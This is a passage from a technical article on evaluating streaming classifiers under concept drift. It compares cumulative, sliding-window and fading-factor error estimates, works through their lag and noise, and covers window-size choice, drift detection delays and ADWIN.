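The guarantee applies to a stretch of predictions that the evaluator chose in advance. Someone who watches the curve and reports the most striking stretch will see large deviations more often than δ suggests. In the electricity run, for example, the error over blocks of 4,500 records ranged from 12.2% in the first to 25.4% in the ninth. For a single block chosen beforehand, the margin at 95% is 2.0 points. Covering all ten blocks at once, with a failure probability of 0.5% for each, widens the margin to 2.6 points. The gap of 13.2 points is far larger than two such margins, so the models faced a higher risk in the ninth block, though the bound does not show whether the models were worse or the records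 harder to predict. For continuous monitoring, Choe and Ramdas construct confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every time simultaneously.

The bound is general partly because it leaves the meaning of "risk" open. Choe and Ramdas describe the source of the outcomes as a player called Reality, who may choose each outcome's distribution even after seeing the forecasts. Reality may also make outcomes certain, in which case rᵢ equals eᵢ, the luck is zero, and the bound is true but uninformative. The average risk adds information to the observed score only to the extent that the labels are random given the past.

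### Which model the error describes

Blum, Kalai and Langford studied almost the same procedure under the name progressive validation. They set aside m examples for testing, test a model on the first, add that example to the training set, retrain, and repeat with each remaining example. The estimate is the average of the m errors.

Unlike the bound above, their analysis assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Under that assumption, the estimate satisfies the same Hoeffding bounds as an ordinary test on m holdout examples, and its variance is no larger than that of a test of the same predictor on m fresh examples. The evaluator can therefore train on the test examples without making the error estimate less reliable.

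Blum and colleagues also construct an artificial task in which the extra training matters. One of its many yes/no features is a perfect predictor. The learner discards every feature that some example contradicts and takes a majority vote of the rest. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining features, so the accuracy stays near 50% until only a few are left and then rises quickly to 100%. In a simulation with 1,000 repetitions, progressive validation produced much better predictors than a holdout split, because a few more training examples could bring the learner to the point where accuracy rises.

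Blum and colleagues attach the estimate to a composite predictor that picks one of the m models at random for each example it labels, not to the last model. When the distribution is fixed, each model's conditional risk is its true error, so the average of these risks over the run is the composite predictor's true error.

This interpretation fails under drift. In the example of the property reader who buys a house halfway through the stream, a learner that adapts within a few articles has an average risk close to zero, because nearly every model was right while it was in use. The composite predictor, which picks one of these models at random, would today pick an old one about half the time. Old models now get every article wrong, so its current error is about 50%. Under drift, the prequential error describes the learner's performance over the period, with each model scored under the conditions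 at the time it was used.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method that monitors a fixed model after its release and raises an alarm only if its risk has increased significantly. Because the model doesn't change, an increase in its average risk can only come from a change in the data. In test-then-train evaluation, the learner changes too, so the average combines the effects of both changes.

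### What a claim about the future needs

Dawid's slides give the purpose of prequential analysis as assessing future performance by means of past performance. The martingale bound covers only the past. For the next prediction we can write

rₙ₊₁ ≤ (1/n) Σeᵢ + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) + [rₙ₊₁ − (1/n) Σrᵢ]

The first term is the observed error and the second allows for chance. The term in brackets is the next model's risk minus the average risk over the scored period, and no number of past labels makes it small. If the property reader buys the house tonight, a learner that made no errors on the last 1,000 articles will be wrong on the first article tomorrow. An evaluator who uses a recent error as a forecast has to assume that the near future resembles the scored past.

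Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, formalize this assumption with a quantity they call the discrepancy. For each model in a class of fixed models, they subtract a weighted average of its conditional risks on past examples from its conditional risk on the next example. The discrepancy is the largest such difference in the class. It is zero if the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the weights add up to 1. Because the models are fixed, the discrepancy measures changes in the data, not changes caused by learning. Their earlier paper, *Time series prediction and online learning* (2016), proves guarantees for predictors produced by online learning, including on non-stationary data.

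The distribution can change without producing a discrepancy. One of Kuznetsov and Mohri's examples is a counter that moves up or down by one at each step, with fixed probabilities. The distribution of its position can keep changing for a long time. But a model that predicts a fixed mixture of "one up" and "one down" has the same expected loss at every position, so its past losses remain a fair guide to its future losses. The discrepancy therefore depends on the models and the loss as well as the data. Under some additional assumptions, Kuznetsov and Mohri can estimate it from the data.

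A sliding window gives weight 1/w to each of the last w predictions and none to earlier ones, which in effect assumes that the latest examples are most like the next one. Suppose the counter's probabilities of moving up and down depend on its position. Equal weights on the whole past then generally leave a discrepancy, which vanishes if we count only the past occasions when the counter was at its current position, however long ago they were. Electricity prices may behave similarly, since earlier winter evenings could be a better guide to the next winter evening than the afternoon just before it. A sliding window can't give more weight to such similar occasions, because it selects predictions only by age.

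## How the sliding window works and how it responds to drift

A sliding window of size w averages the losses of the last w predictions and ignores everything older. If eₖ is the loss on example k, the sliding-window error after example i is

P_w(i) = (1/w) · Σ eₖ, with the sum over k = i − w + 1, ..., i

Under the 0-1 loss, the sliding-window error is the share of wrong answers among the last w predictions. Papers that report "windowed accuracy" give 1 minus this error.

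### Two ways to favour recent losses

The evaluator doesn't have to add up w losses at every step. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues give an update that keeps a running sum S and a list E with w slots, all zero at the start:

```
p ← ((i − 1) mod w) + 1      (slot to reuse)
S ← S − E[p] + e_i           (remove the old loss, add the new one)
E[p] ← e_i                   (overwrite the slot)
P_w ← S / min(w, i)
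```

The slot number p runs from 1 to w and then starts again, so the slot due for reuse holds the loss from w steps earlier. This list is a circular buffer. Dividing by min(w, i) accounts for the start of the stream, when there are fewer than w losses.

The alternative is a fading factor, a number α just below 1 such as 0.999. At each step the evaluator multiplies every older loss by α, which takes only two running sums:

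```
S_α ← e_i + α · S_α
N_α ← 1 + α · N_α
P_α ← S_α / N_α
```

S_α is the sum of the faded losses and N_α is the sum of their weights, so S_α/N_α is a weighted average of the losses. As the stream grows, N_α approaches 1/(1 − α), which is 1,000 for α = 0.999, so this fading factor corresponds roughly to a window of 1,000 examples. MOA's textbook chapter on classification gives the correspondence as α ∼ 1/w, where w is the window size, but it should be 1 − α ∼ 1/w. For a window of 1,000, the chapter's formula would give α = 0.001, and the average would consist almost entirely of the latest loss.

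The ten-example electricity stream from earlier shows both updates at work, here with w = 4 and α = 0.75.

| i | Loss | Loss leaving the window | Sliding-window error | Faded error | Cumulative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | none | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | none | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
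| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

At the end, the sliding-window error is 25% and the faded error is 24%. Both are much closer to the current model's true error of 20% than the cumulative error of 40% is, though with so few losses this is partly luck. The two methods differ at example 8, where the learner makes a mistake. The sliding-window error stays at 25% because the mistake on example 4 leaves the window at the same step, while the faded error jumps from 24% to 45%.

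The window uses memory because the evaluator has to know which loss to subtract. For the 0-1 loss, one bit per prediction is enough, so a window of 1,000 takes 125 bytes. That is negligible on a laptop, but it matters when the learner tracks its own accuracy on a small device. *Dynamic Ensemble Size Adjustment for Memory Constrained Mondrian Forest* (2022) describes a learner that does this under a tight memory limit. It compares a binary window with a fading average, which it considers because of the window's memory use, and sets the fading factor to 0.995.

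Computing more than an error rate requires more storage. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, keep a table that counts every combination of true and predicted label. A sliding window also requires a queue of the last w pairs of label and prediction, so memory grows with w, while fading needs only the table. The time per update has the same bound for both methods and doesn't depend on the length of the stream. For very large windows, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues suggest exponential histograms, which summarise the older losses in buckets instead of storing each one.

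Sliding windows and fading also discount old losses differently. In a window, a loss has weight 1/w for w steps and then none. Suppose a sensor fails briefly and causes 50 extra mistakes in a row. With w = 1,000, the sliding-window error rises by 5 percentage points as the mistakes enter the window, stays there, and drops by 5 points as they leave, although nothing has happened to the learner at that moment. Prati and de Faria list these abrupt shifts as a drawback of windows. Fading avoids them, but a loss's weight never reaches zero. With α = 0.999, the weight halves every 693 steps and is still 5% of its original value after 3,000 steps.

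### Why a window of recent losses shows adaptation

Researchers use a sliding window under drift because it discards losses from the old concept. By w steps after an abrupt drift, every loss in the window comes from a prediction made under the new concept. The error curve rises as wrong answers fill the window while the learner keeps predicting by the old rule, then falls if the learner adapts and correct answers replace them. *Efficient Online Evaluation of Big Data Stream Classifiers* (Bifet, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2015) therefore proposes a "real-time" measure, the average over a recent window whose data match the current distribution.

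The curve lags behind the learner, however, and an invented example shows by how much. A learner has a steady error of 10%. At a drift its error jumps to 50%, and after d further examples it is

r(d) = 10% + 40% · exp(−d/200)

After the drift, the learner's excess error starts at 0.4 and shrinks by about 63% every 200 examples. Over the whole recovery, the learner makes about 0.4 · 200 = 80 more mistakes than it would have made without the drift.

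To find the expected sliding-window error, add up the excess inside the window and divide by w. While d is at most w, the window holds all the predictions since the drift and some from before it, which contribute no excess:

P_w = 10% + (80/w) · (1 − exp(−d/200))

Once d exceeds w, the window covers only the predictions from d − w to d after the drift:

P_w = 10% + (80/w) · (exp(−(d − w)/200) − exp(−d/200))

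| Examples since the drift | True error | Window, w = 100 | Window, w = 1,000 | Fading, α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 41.2% | 27.7% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 34.3% | 41.5% | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| 200 | 24.7% | 29.1% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 17.3% | 15.2% |
| 1,000 | 10.3% | 10.3% | 17.9% | 13.6% |
| 1,500 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

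With w = 1,000, the curve peaks at 17.9% 1,000 examples after the drift, when the learner's true error is back to 10.3%. With w = 100, it peaks at 41.5% 100 examples after the drift, when the true error is 34.3%. Both curves are too low at first because their windows still contain successes under the old concept, and too high later because the windows still contain the first mistakes under the new one.

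In both cases the peak comes exactly w steps after the drift. The reason is visible in the change from one step to the next:

P_w(i) − P_w(i − 1) = (eᵢ − eᵢ₋w) / w

The curve rises when the loss entering the window is larger, on average, than the loss leaving it. This happens during the first w steps after the drift, because the losses leaving are from before the drift, when the error was 10%, and the losses entering are from a learner with a higher error. After that, the losses leaving are from the recovery. They are larger on average than those entering because the error has been falling, so the curve falls.

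The position of the peak therefore depends on the window length, not on how quickly the learner recovers. If the curve turns after 1,000 examples, that is because the window holds 1,000 examples, not because the learner needed that many to begin recovering. A learner four times faster, with 50 in place of 200 in the formula, also peaks at d = 1,000, but at an error of 12.0%. A learner with 500 in the formula peaks at the same point, at 27.3%. The height of the peak does describe the learner's loss from the drift, because it depends on the number of extra mistakes in the first w predictions.

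This reasoning holds only if the error jumps abruptly and then falls steadily, staying above its old level for the first w steps. The peak comes earlier if the new concept is easier and the error soon drops below 10%, and later if the drift is gradual and the error climbs for a while. On a real stream, chance also moves the peak by some steps in either direction.

Once N_α has settled, the faded error moves a fraction 1 − α of the way towards the newest loss at each step. On average it rises while the learner's true error is above it, and it peaks when the two are equal. In the example it peaks after about 400 examples, at 15.3%. The peak would come after about 160 examples for the learner with 50 in the formula and after about 610 for one with 400, so its position does depend on how fast the learner recovers. The faded error is also slower to return to its old level. The true error is within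 1 point of its old level after 738 examples. The sliding-window error takes 790 examples with w = 100 and 1,415 with w = 1,000, while the faded error takes about 2,300.

Incremental drift, such as the slow wear of a sensor, produces a constant lag instead of a peak. If the error rises by the same small amount at every step, the sliding-window error equals the true error about w/2 steps earlier. Prati and de Faria derive the corresponding lag for fading, which is 1/(1 − α) − 1 steps, or 999 for α = 0.999. When the error rises by 1 point per 1,000 examples, the error over a window of 1,000 is about half a point too low, and the faded error with α = 0.999 is about 1 point too low.

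Some software, such as CapyMOA's *ClassificationWindowedEvaluator*, computes the windowed score only once every w examples, on windows laid end to end. CapyMOA's documentation warns about leftover examples when w does not divide the length of the stream. Each point on the resulting curve is a correct value of P_w, but the curve can miss the peak. In the example with w = 1,000, the highest point is 17.9% if the drift falls on a boundary between two windows. If it falls about 140 examples before a boundary, the extra mistakes split evenly between two windows and the highest point is 14.0%. Two runs of the same learner could therefore have peaks about 4 percentage points apart only because of where the boundaries lay.

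### How the cumulative error hides a late drift

The cumulative error reacts to the same drift in proportion to how early it comes. If n examples came before the drift, the cumulative error d steps later is

P = 10% + 80 · (1 − exp(−d/200)) / (n + d)

The 80 extra mistakes are the same, but the number that divides them grows with the stream.

| Examples before the drift | Highest cumulative error after it | Highest sliding-window error, w = 1,000 |
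|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.9% | 17.9% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% | 17.9% |
| 100,000 | 10.1% | 17.9% |

After 100,000 examples, the drift raises the cumulative error by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice on a plot. Even if the learner never recovered and its error rate stayed at 50%, the cumulative error would take another 33,000 examples to rise from 10% to 20%.

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues measured the effect with the Page-Hinkley test, which raises an alarm when the average of a series has increased. The test adds up how far each value lies above the running mean, minus a tolerance, and raises the alarm when this sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. They applied it to different error estimates on four artificial streams, each with one abrupt drift, which came after 128,000 examples on LED and 32,000 on the others. They used two versions of the Hoeffding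 tree on each stream and ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

Given the cumulative error, the test missed the drift in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, Waveform with the stronger tree, it took 19,698 examples on average to detect the drift. Given the sliding-window error with w = 1,000, it detected the drift in every run, after 725 to 3,765 examples on average depending on the combination. With w = 5,000, detection took longer in all eight combinations, and in one of them the test missed the drift in two of the ten runs.

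The test failed with the cumulative error partly because of its settings. The tolerance was 10 points, so only an error more than 10 points above its running mean could add to the sum, and a cumulative error rarely moves that far late in a stream. A more sensitive test might have detected some of these drifts, but it would still have had to pick them out of a much smaller movement.

### Averaging the curve gives back the cumulative error

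Papers often average the windowed curve over the whole stream and call the result something like mean windowed accuracy. This average is almost the same as the cumulative score.

The reason is that every loss in the middle of the stream belongs to exactly w windows and has weight 1/w in each, so it contributes its full value once. Only the losses near the ends belong to fewer windows. If the stream has n examples and the evaluator averages over all complete windows, then

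mean of P_w = (1/(n − w + 1)) · Σ cₖ · eₖ

where cₖ is 1 for all examples except the first and last w − 1. At the start, cₖ climbs from 1/w towards 1, and at the end it falls back in the same way.

For the 45,312 electricity records and w = 1,000, 43,314 losses have full weight. The mean of the window errors can differ from the cumulative error by at most (w − 1)/n, or 2.2 percentage points. A gap that large would require nearly all the mistakes, or nearly all the correct answers, to be at the two ends of the stream, which is unrealistic. If the error rate stays within a band of 20 points, this effect causes a gap of less than half a point. When w divides n, windows laid end to end give no gap, because the mean of the block errors equals the cumulative error. The same argument applies to fading, since the weights that a loss receives over time add up to nearly 1.

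The ends of the stream affect the mean windowed error more when the stream is short. In the ten-example table, the mean over the seven complete windows is 35.7%, while the cumulative error is 40%. Including the three incomplete windows at the start raises the mean to 51.7%, because the first loss then counts in full at example 1, by half at example 2 and by a third at example 3. With w = 1,000, including the incomplete windows would give the first loss about 7.5 times the weight of a loss in the middle of the stream. If the mean windowed accuracy differs noticeably from the cumulative accuracy, the difference therefore comes from the ends of the stream, usually from early training.

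*Experimenting with prequential variations for data stream learning evaluation* compared a basic window, a sliding window and fading factors by how well they matched the real accuracy, particularly over the whole data flow, and favoured the sliding window. However, accuracy over the whole flow can be computed without a window, by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of predictions.

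The sliding window adds information about how the error changes over time. In the worked example, the area between the windowed curve and the 10% line is 80 mistakes for every choice of w. A longer window only spreads them into a lower and wider bump. Averaging the curve into a single number keeps those 80 mistakes, which the cumulative error already includes, but loses the information about when they happened.

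### The convergence theorem and its limits

Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues also state a theorem for the sliding window. Under the same assumptions as their theorem on the cumulative error, the sliding-window error tends to the Bayes error B as the stream grows, if w is large enough.

With a fixed window size w, the sliding-window error does not converge to the Bayes error B. Once the learner has reached B, each loss is 1 with probability B and 0 otherwise, so the average of w losses keeps fluctuating around B with a standard deviation of √(B(1 − B)/w), however long the stream runs. On LED, where B is 26%, a window of 1,000 examples gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points. About one value in twenty lies more than 2.7 points from 26%, whether the stream has run for a hundred thousand examples or a million.

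The proof applies the law of large numbers to the losses that come after the learner has nearly reached B. That law needs the number of those losses to grow without limit, but a window never holds more than w of them. The theorem therefore depends on the window being "large enough", and each smaller margin of error requires a larger window. Two weaker statements hold. The expected value of P_w(i) tends to B for every fixed w, and P_w(i) itself tends to B if the window grows with the stream, for example if it always covers the last tenth.

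Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues claim only an approximate limit for the faded error. Prati and de Faria calculate that, for independent examples and a model that no longer changes, its variance equals that of an ordinary average over (1 + α)/(1 − α) examples. For α = 0.999 that is 1,999 examples, so the standard deviation of the faded error on LED would stay at about 1 percentage point.

These fluctuations are easy to overlook in published plots. The curves that Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues compared with the holdout error were averages over ten runs, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about three. A single real stream provides only one run. Neighbouring windows also share most of their losses. With w = 1,000, two values 100 steps apart have 900 losses in common, so the curve changes slowly, and a chance rise and fall in the error can look like a drift followed by a recovery.

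Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues also argue that the convergence results support using faded errors on drifting data. *Online Learning With Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments* (2020), for example, follows them. It uses a fading factor of 0.99 and cites the proof of convergence to the Bayes error on stationary data, although it studies changing data. It also plots the G-mean, the geometric mean of the accuracies on the separate classes, which is not an average of losses, so the theorem does not cover it. Its curves are still usable because they average 50 repetitions and include error bars.

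The martingale bound from the previous section is a better justification under drift because it doesn't require independence or stationarity. At a moment chosen in advance, the error over a window of 1,000 examples is within 4.3 percentage points of the average risk of the last 1,000 models, with 95% probability. A longer stream doesn't improve this precision.

### When the windowed error exceeds the cumulative error

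The 2013 paper also contains a lemma: the cumulative error is always at least as large as the sliding-window error, if w is much smaller than i. The proof starts from an identity that holds on every stream:

i · P(i) = (i − w) · A + w · P_w(i)

Here A is the average loss of all predictions made before the window. The cumulative error is a weighted average of A and the sliding-window error P_w(i), so it is at least as large as P_w(i) exactly when the learner did at least as badly before the window as inside it. This condition follows from an assumption, made in a footnote to the proof, that the error falls as the learner sees more examples.

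After a drift the assumption fails. In the worked example with 10,000 earlier examples and w = 1,000, the sliding-window error peaks at 17.9%, when the cumulative error is 10.7%. The sliding-window error stays higher until about 1,490 examples after the drift, then drops below the cumulative error, which still includes the 80 extra mistakes. This reversed order also appears in the ninth block for the Hoeffding tree on the electricity data.

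The lemma can fail on a stationary stream too. After a million LED examples, a learner that reached the Bayes error early has a cumulative error very close to 26%, while its sliding-window error still varies by a point or two on either side. The sliding-window error is therefore above the cumulative error about half the time, by chance. The precision of the sliding-window error depends on the window size w, so the lemma can't improve it. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues reason that once the cumulative error is within 1 point of its average, the sliding-window error is at least as close, but with w = 1,000 the corresponding margin is 4.3 points.

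The identity is more useful than the lemma because it makes a plot with both curves easy to interpret. Where the windowed curve is above the cumulative one, the learner has made more mistakes per prediction inside the window than before it. Chance, a slow learner or a harder concept could each cause this.

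## Choosing the window size

A long window gives a steady curve that lags behind the learner, while a short one follows the learner closely but adds noise. Many researchers use their software's default. *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift* (Barros, Santos and Barddal, 2022) uses MOA's default of 1,000 examples for artificial streams of 10,000 to 2 million examples, each with four evenly spaced drifts. For 1,000 steps after each drift, the window contains losses from two concepts. Across the four drifts, this affects 40% of the shortest stream but only 0.2% of the longest.

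### Noise

If the losses are independent and each prediction is wrong with probability p, the standard error of the sliding-window error is √(p(1 − p)/w). For p = 20%, it is 4.0 percentage points with w = 100, 1.3 points with w = 1,000 and 0.4 points with w = 10,000. Halving the standard error requires a window four times as long. The martingale bound, which also holds under drift, gives a margin of 4.3 points for w = 1,000 at 95% confidence, compared with 2.5 points for two standard errors.

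Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues also derive a window size from the noise, but their formula doesn't match their figures. They take the worst case, p = 50%, and require the 95% interval, which extends 2 standard errors either side of the estimate, to be no wider than ε. This gives ε = 4 · √(0.25/w), which is 6.3% for w = 1,000. The paper gives 3%, which is about half the interval's width. An interval with a total width of 3 percentage points would need about 4,400 examples.

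Readers of an error curve usually want to know whether the error has changed, and detecting a change takes more data than estimating one value. The difference in error between two non-overlapping windows of size w has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/w), where p is the error rate. With p = 20%, a 5-point difference equals two standard errors when w = 512, while a 1-point difference requires w = 12,800 to reach the same threshold.

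With an artificial stream, the experimenter can average several runs to reduce noise without lengthening the window. Averaging ten independent runs with w = 100 gives the same noise as one run with w = 1,000, but with a tenth of the lag.

### Lag and the best size under steady drift

Suppose the learner's error rises by s at every step. The sliding-window error lags by about w/2 steps, so it is too low by about s · w/2. If σ² is the variance of a single loss, the expected squared distance between the sliding-window error and the current model's true error is

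σ²/w + s²w²/4

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window grows, and the second is lag, which grows. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −σ²/w² + s²w/2 = 0, so the best size is

w = (2σ²/s²)^(1/3)

At an error near 20%, σ² is 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16. If the error rises by 1 percentage point per 1,000 examples (s = 0.00001), the best window has about 1,470 examples. If it rises ten times as fast (s = 0.0001), the best window has about 320. The table gives the typical distance from the true error, which is the square root of the expression above.

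| Window size | Error rises 1 point per 1,000 examples | Error rises 10 points per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 320 | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 5.2 points |
| 1,470 | 1.3 points | 7.4 points |
| 3,000 | 1.7 points | 15.0 points |

The default of 1,000 does well under the slow drift and badly under the fast one. A window twice the best size increases the typical distance by 29%, while a window half the best size increases it by 19%. When the speed of the drift is uncertain, it is therefore safer to err toward a slightly shorter window.

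On a real stream, s is unknown and changes over time, so the formula gives only an order of magnitude. It also assumes that the evaluator wants the current model's error on a live stream. Someone plotting a finished experiment can move each value back by w/2 steps, to the middle of its window, which removes the lag under steady drift. Someone who wants the average error over the past week of electricity records needs w = 336 and has no lag to correct, because the window covers exactly that week.

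*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of drift detectors, describes a similar trade-off for algorithms that compare two windows of results. Large windows may miss rapid drifts, and small ones may miss gradual changes because of noise. For example, if the error rises by 1 point per 1,000 examples, two neighbouring windows of 100 losses differ by 0.1 points on average, while the standard error of their difference is 5.7 points.

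The formula doesn't apply after an abrupt drift. If the error jumps and then stays at its new level, the best window contains exactly the predictions made since the jump. This window grows by one prediction at each step, so no fixed w stays optimal.

### When losses come in clusters

The standard error above assumes independent losses, but mistakes on real streams often come in clusters. Prati and de Faria measured the effect on a faded error with α = 0.98. They used a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, and froze it so that learning could not affect the result. On the electricity stream, the variance of the faded error was 9.0 times what independent losses would give.

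Their formula for this factor is

κ = 1 + 2 · Σ αᵈ · ρ_d, with the sum over d = 1, 2, 3, ...

where ρ_d is the correlation between losses d steps apart. If a mistake makes further mistakes likely over the next hundred records, many terms of the sum are positive and κ is large. The formula gives 8.8 for the electricity stream, close to the measured 9.0, but only 1.04 for Airlines, a stream of flight records. With independent losses, α = 0.98 is as precise as an ordinary average of 99 predictions. On the electricity stream it is as precise as an average of 11.

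The correlation between neighbouring losses is not enough to estimate κ. Prati and de Faria also computed κ for the classifier's recall, the share of one class that it recognises. On the electricity stream κ was 20.8, but a shortcut that uses only the correlation between neighbouring values gave 5.3, because the real correlations fade more slowly than the shortcut assumes.

The large variance doesn't contradict the martingale bound, which limits only the random difference between the losses and the risk. Errors cluster because the risk changes. If some evenings are harder to classify, the classifier makes more mistakes throughout those evenings, and the error over a short window rises during them and falls afterward.

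That movement is signal if the question is how the learner did last night, but noise if the question is whether the learner is getting worse over the season. In the second case, σ² in the formula for the best size should include the factor κ. Multiplying σ² by nine makes the best window about 2.1 times as long, from 1,470 to 3,070 for the slow drift and from 320 to 660 for the fast one. These figures are rough because κ differs for other window lengths and because, as Prati and de Faria point out, their measurement may include some real drift, although they subtracted a moving average over 1,001 steps.

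### Matching a fading factor to a window

To compare a fading factor with a window, we need to know which α corresponds to which w. Two natural requirements lead to the same answer. The losses in a window have an average age of (w − 1)/2 steps, and under fading the weighted average age is α/(1 − α). Setting these equal gives

α = (w − 1)/(w + 1)

With this α, the effective sample size of the faded error, (1 + α)/(1 − α), is exactly w, so the faded error has the same lag as the window error under steady drift and the same variance when losses are independent. For w = 1,000, α is 0.998. A factor of 0.999 matches a window of 1,999, about twice the 1,000 given by the rule 1 − α ∼ 1/w.

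Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues compared windows of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with fading factors of 0.997 to 0.9994, and plotted w = 1,000 beside α = 0.997, which has an effective sample size of 666. They seem to have chosen the pairs so that the weight of a loss falls to about 5% after w steps (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is 0.0496). This rule is based on how long a loss noticeably affects the error, but the faded error gives most of its weight to much newer losses. The faded error therefore has a shorter memory than the window it is paired with, which alone would make it react faster.

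### Detection delay grows with the window

The Page-Hinkley experiment from the previous section also shows how the window size affects detection speed. The test raised an alarm when its running sum reached 100. One version of the Hoeffding tree predicts the most common class in each leaf, while the other, adaptive naive Bayes, can use a naive Bayes model there instead.

On LED with adaptive naive Bayes, the average delay was 725 examples with w = 1,000 and 1,146, 1,503, 1,836 and 2,162 with windows of 2,000 to 5,000. A short calculation accounts for these numbers. If the learner's error jumps by Δ and stays there, the sliding-window error after d steps is Δ · d/w above its old level. It passes the test's tolerance of 0.1 after d₀ = 0.1w/Δ steps. From then on, the amount that the test adds at each step grows steadily, and the sum is about Δ(d − d₀)²/(2w). The sum reaches 100 when

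d = 0.1w/Δ + √(200w/Δ)

For Δ = 0.6, this gives delays of 744, 1,150, 1,500, 1,821 and 2,124, all within 3% of the measured values. A jump of 60 points is plausible because the error on a ten-class problem can rise from near the Bayes error of 26% towards the 90% of random guessing. The first part of the delay is proportional to w and the second to √w, so a window five times as long only tripled the delay.

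Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues also conclude that fading factors allow faster detection than windows. The next table gives their average delays for the pair they plotted and for a pair with nearly equal memory (α = 0.999 and w = 2,000).

| Stream and tree | α = 0.997 | w = 1,000 | α = 0.999 | w = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED, most common class | 2,155 | 2,542 | 4,279 | 3,484 |
| LED, adaptive naive Bayes | 486 | 725 | 872 | 1,146 |
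| RandomRBF, most common class | 3,632 | 3,765 | 6,474 (one run missed) | 4,631 |
| RandomRBF, adaptive naive Bayes | 1,416 | 1,617 | 2,454 | 2,397 |
| Random Tree, most common class | 911 | 1,157 | 1,676 | 1,866 |
| Random Tree, adaptive naive Bayes | 800 | 1,054 | 1,481 | 1,718 |
| Waveform, most common class | 1,456 | 1,637 | 2,678 | 2,491 |
| Waveform, adaptive naive Bayes | 836 | 1,069 | 1,420 | 1,622 |

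With α = 0.997 against w = 1,000, fading was faster in all eight combinations. With equal memory, each method was faster in four, so much of the advantage that the paper credits to fading comes from shorter memory. Some of the differences at equal memory are small compared with the variation between runs, but fading was faster in the four combinations where the windowed test raised its alarm within 2,000 examples, before the window had filled with losses from the new concept. The faded error gives the newest loss about twice the weight that a window of equal memory does, so it starts to rise sooner. But after w steps the window contains only new losses, while the faded error has covered 86% of the distance to its new level.

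Using two windows shortens the delay further. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues divided the error over the last 1,000 examples by the error over the last 5,000 and applied the test to this ratio. On LED with adaptive naive Bayes, the delay fell to 397 examples. However, 15 of the 80 runs across the eight combinations raised a false alarm, while the runs with a single window raised none.

### Windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on the same learner

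Bifet and colleagues plotted the accuracy of one Hoeffding tree on the electricity stream with windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or about two days, three weeks and seven months of trading. The curve fluctuated heavily with the 100-example window and was smooth with the 10,000-example window. The 1,000-example curve was the most similar to one from ADWIN, an algorithm that adjusts its window length to the data. Nobody knows the tree's true accuracy on this stream, so the similarity shows only that the two estimates agree.

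A second comparison used a stream of a million examples, with a holdout test as the standard. ADWIN's curve was very close to the holdout curve, while the window of 100 fluctuated and the window of 10,000 lagged. This is better evidence for ADWIN, but the comparison left out the default window of 1,000, so it doesn't show that ADWIN does better than the default.

Other comparisons are less helpful for choosing the window size. *Experimenting with prequential variations for data stream learning evaluation*, by Hidalgo, Maciel and Barros, favoured the sliding window mainly for its accuracy over the whole stream, which hardly depends on w. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues found that the window size and fading factor hardly mattered on their streams without drift, but they called the choice of these values critical for drift detection.

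### How ADWIN sets its own window

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps the longest window of recent losses that shows no clear change in its average. At each step it does the following:

1. It adds the newest loss to the window.
2. It splits the window into an older part with n₀ losses and a newer part with n₁, in every possible way, and computes the average of each part.
3. For each split, it compares the difference between the two averages with a threshold, ε_cut = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)). Here n = n₀ + n₁, m = n₀n₁/n, and δ is a confidence parameter that the user sets.
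4. If the difference exceeds the threshold for any split, it drops losses from the old end of the window and checks again, until no split exceeds the threshold.

The average of the remaining losses is the estimate of the current error. Checking every split of a long window would be slow, so implementations group the losses into buckets and check only the splits between buckets. The time per example then grows only logarithmically with the window length. MOA's *Prequential Cross-Validation Evaluation*, an announcement on the project's website, lists an evaluator that uses ADWIN to estimate accuracy.

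Bifet and colleagues give two guarantees for ADWIN. If the expected loss is constant throughout the window, ADWIN shrinks the window at a given step with probability at most δ. If the window can be split into two parts whose expected average losses differ by more than 2 · ε_cut, then with probability 1 − δ ADWIN shrinks the window to the newer part or to something shorter.

The threshold depends on how much data each part contains. Suppose δ is 0.002 and a learner's error is steady for 10,000 examples, then jumps to a new level and stays there. Ignoring chance, a jump of 40 points passes the threshold after 53 examples, one of 10 points after about 920, and one of 5 points after about 5,300. A jump of 2 points never passes it, because m is always smaller than the number of old losses, and even with m = 10,000 the threshold is about 3 points.

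### What ADWIN leaves to choose

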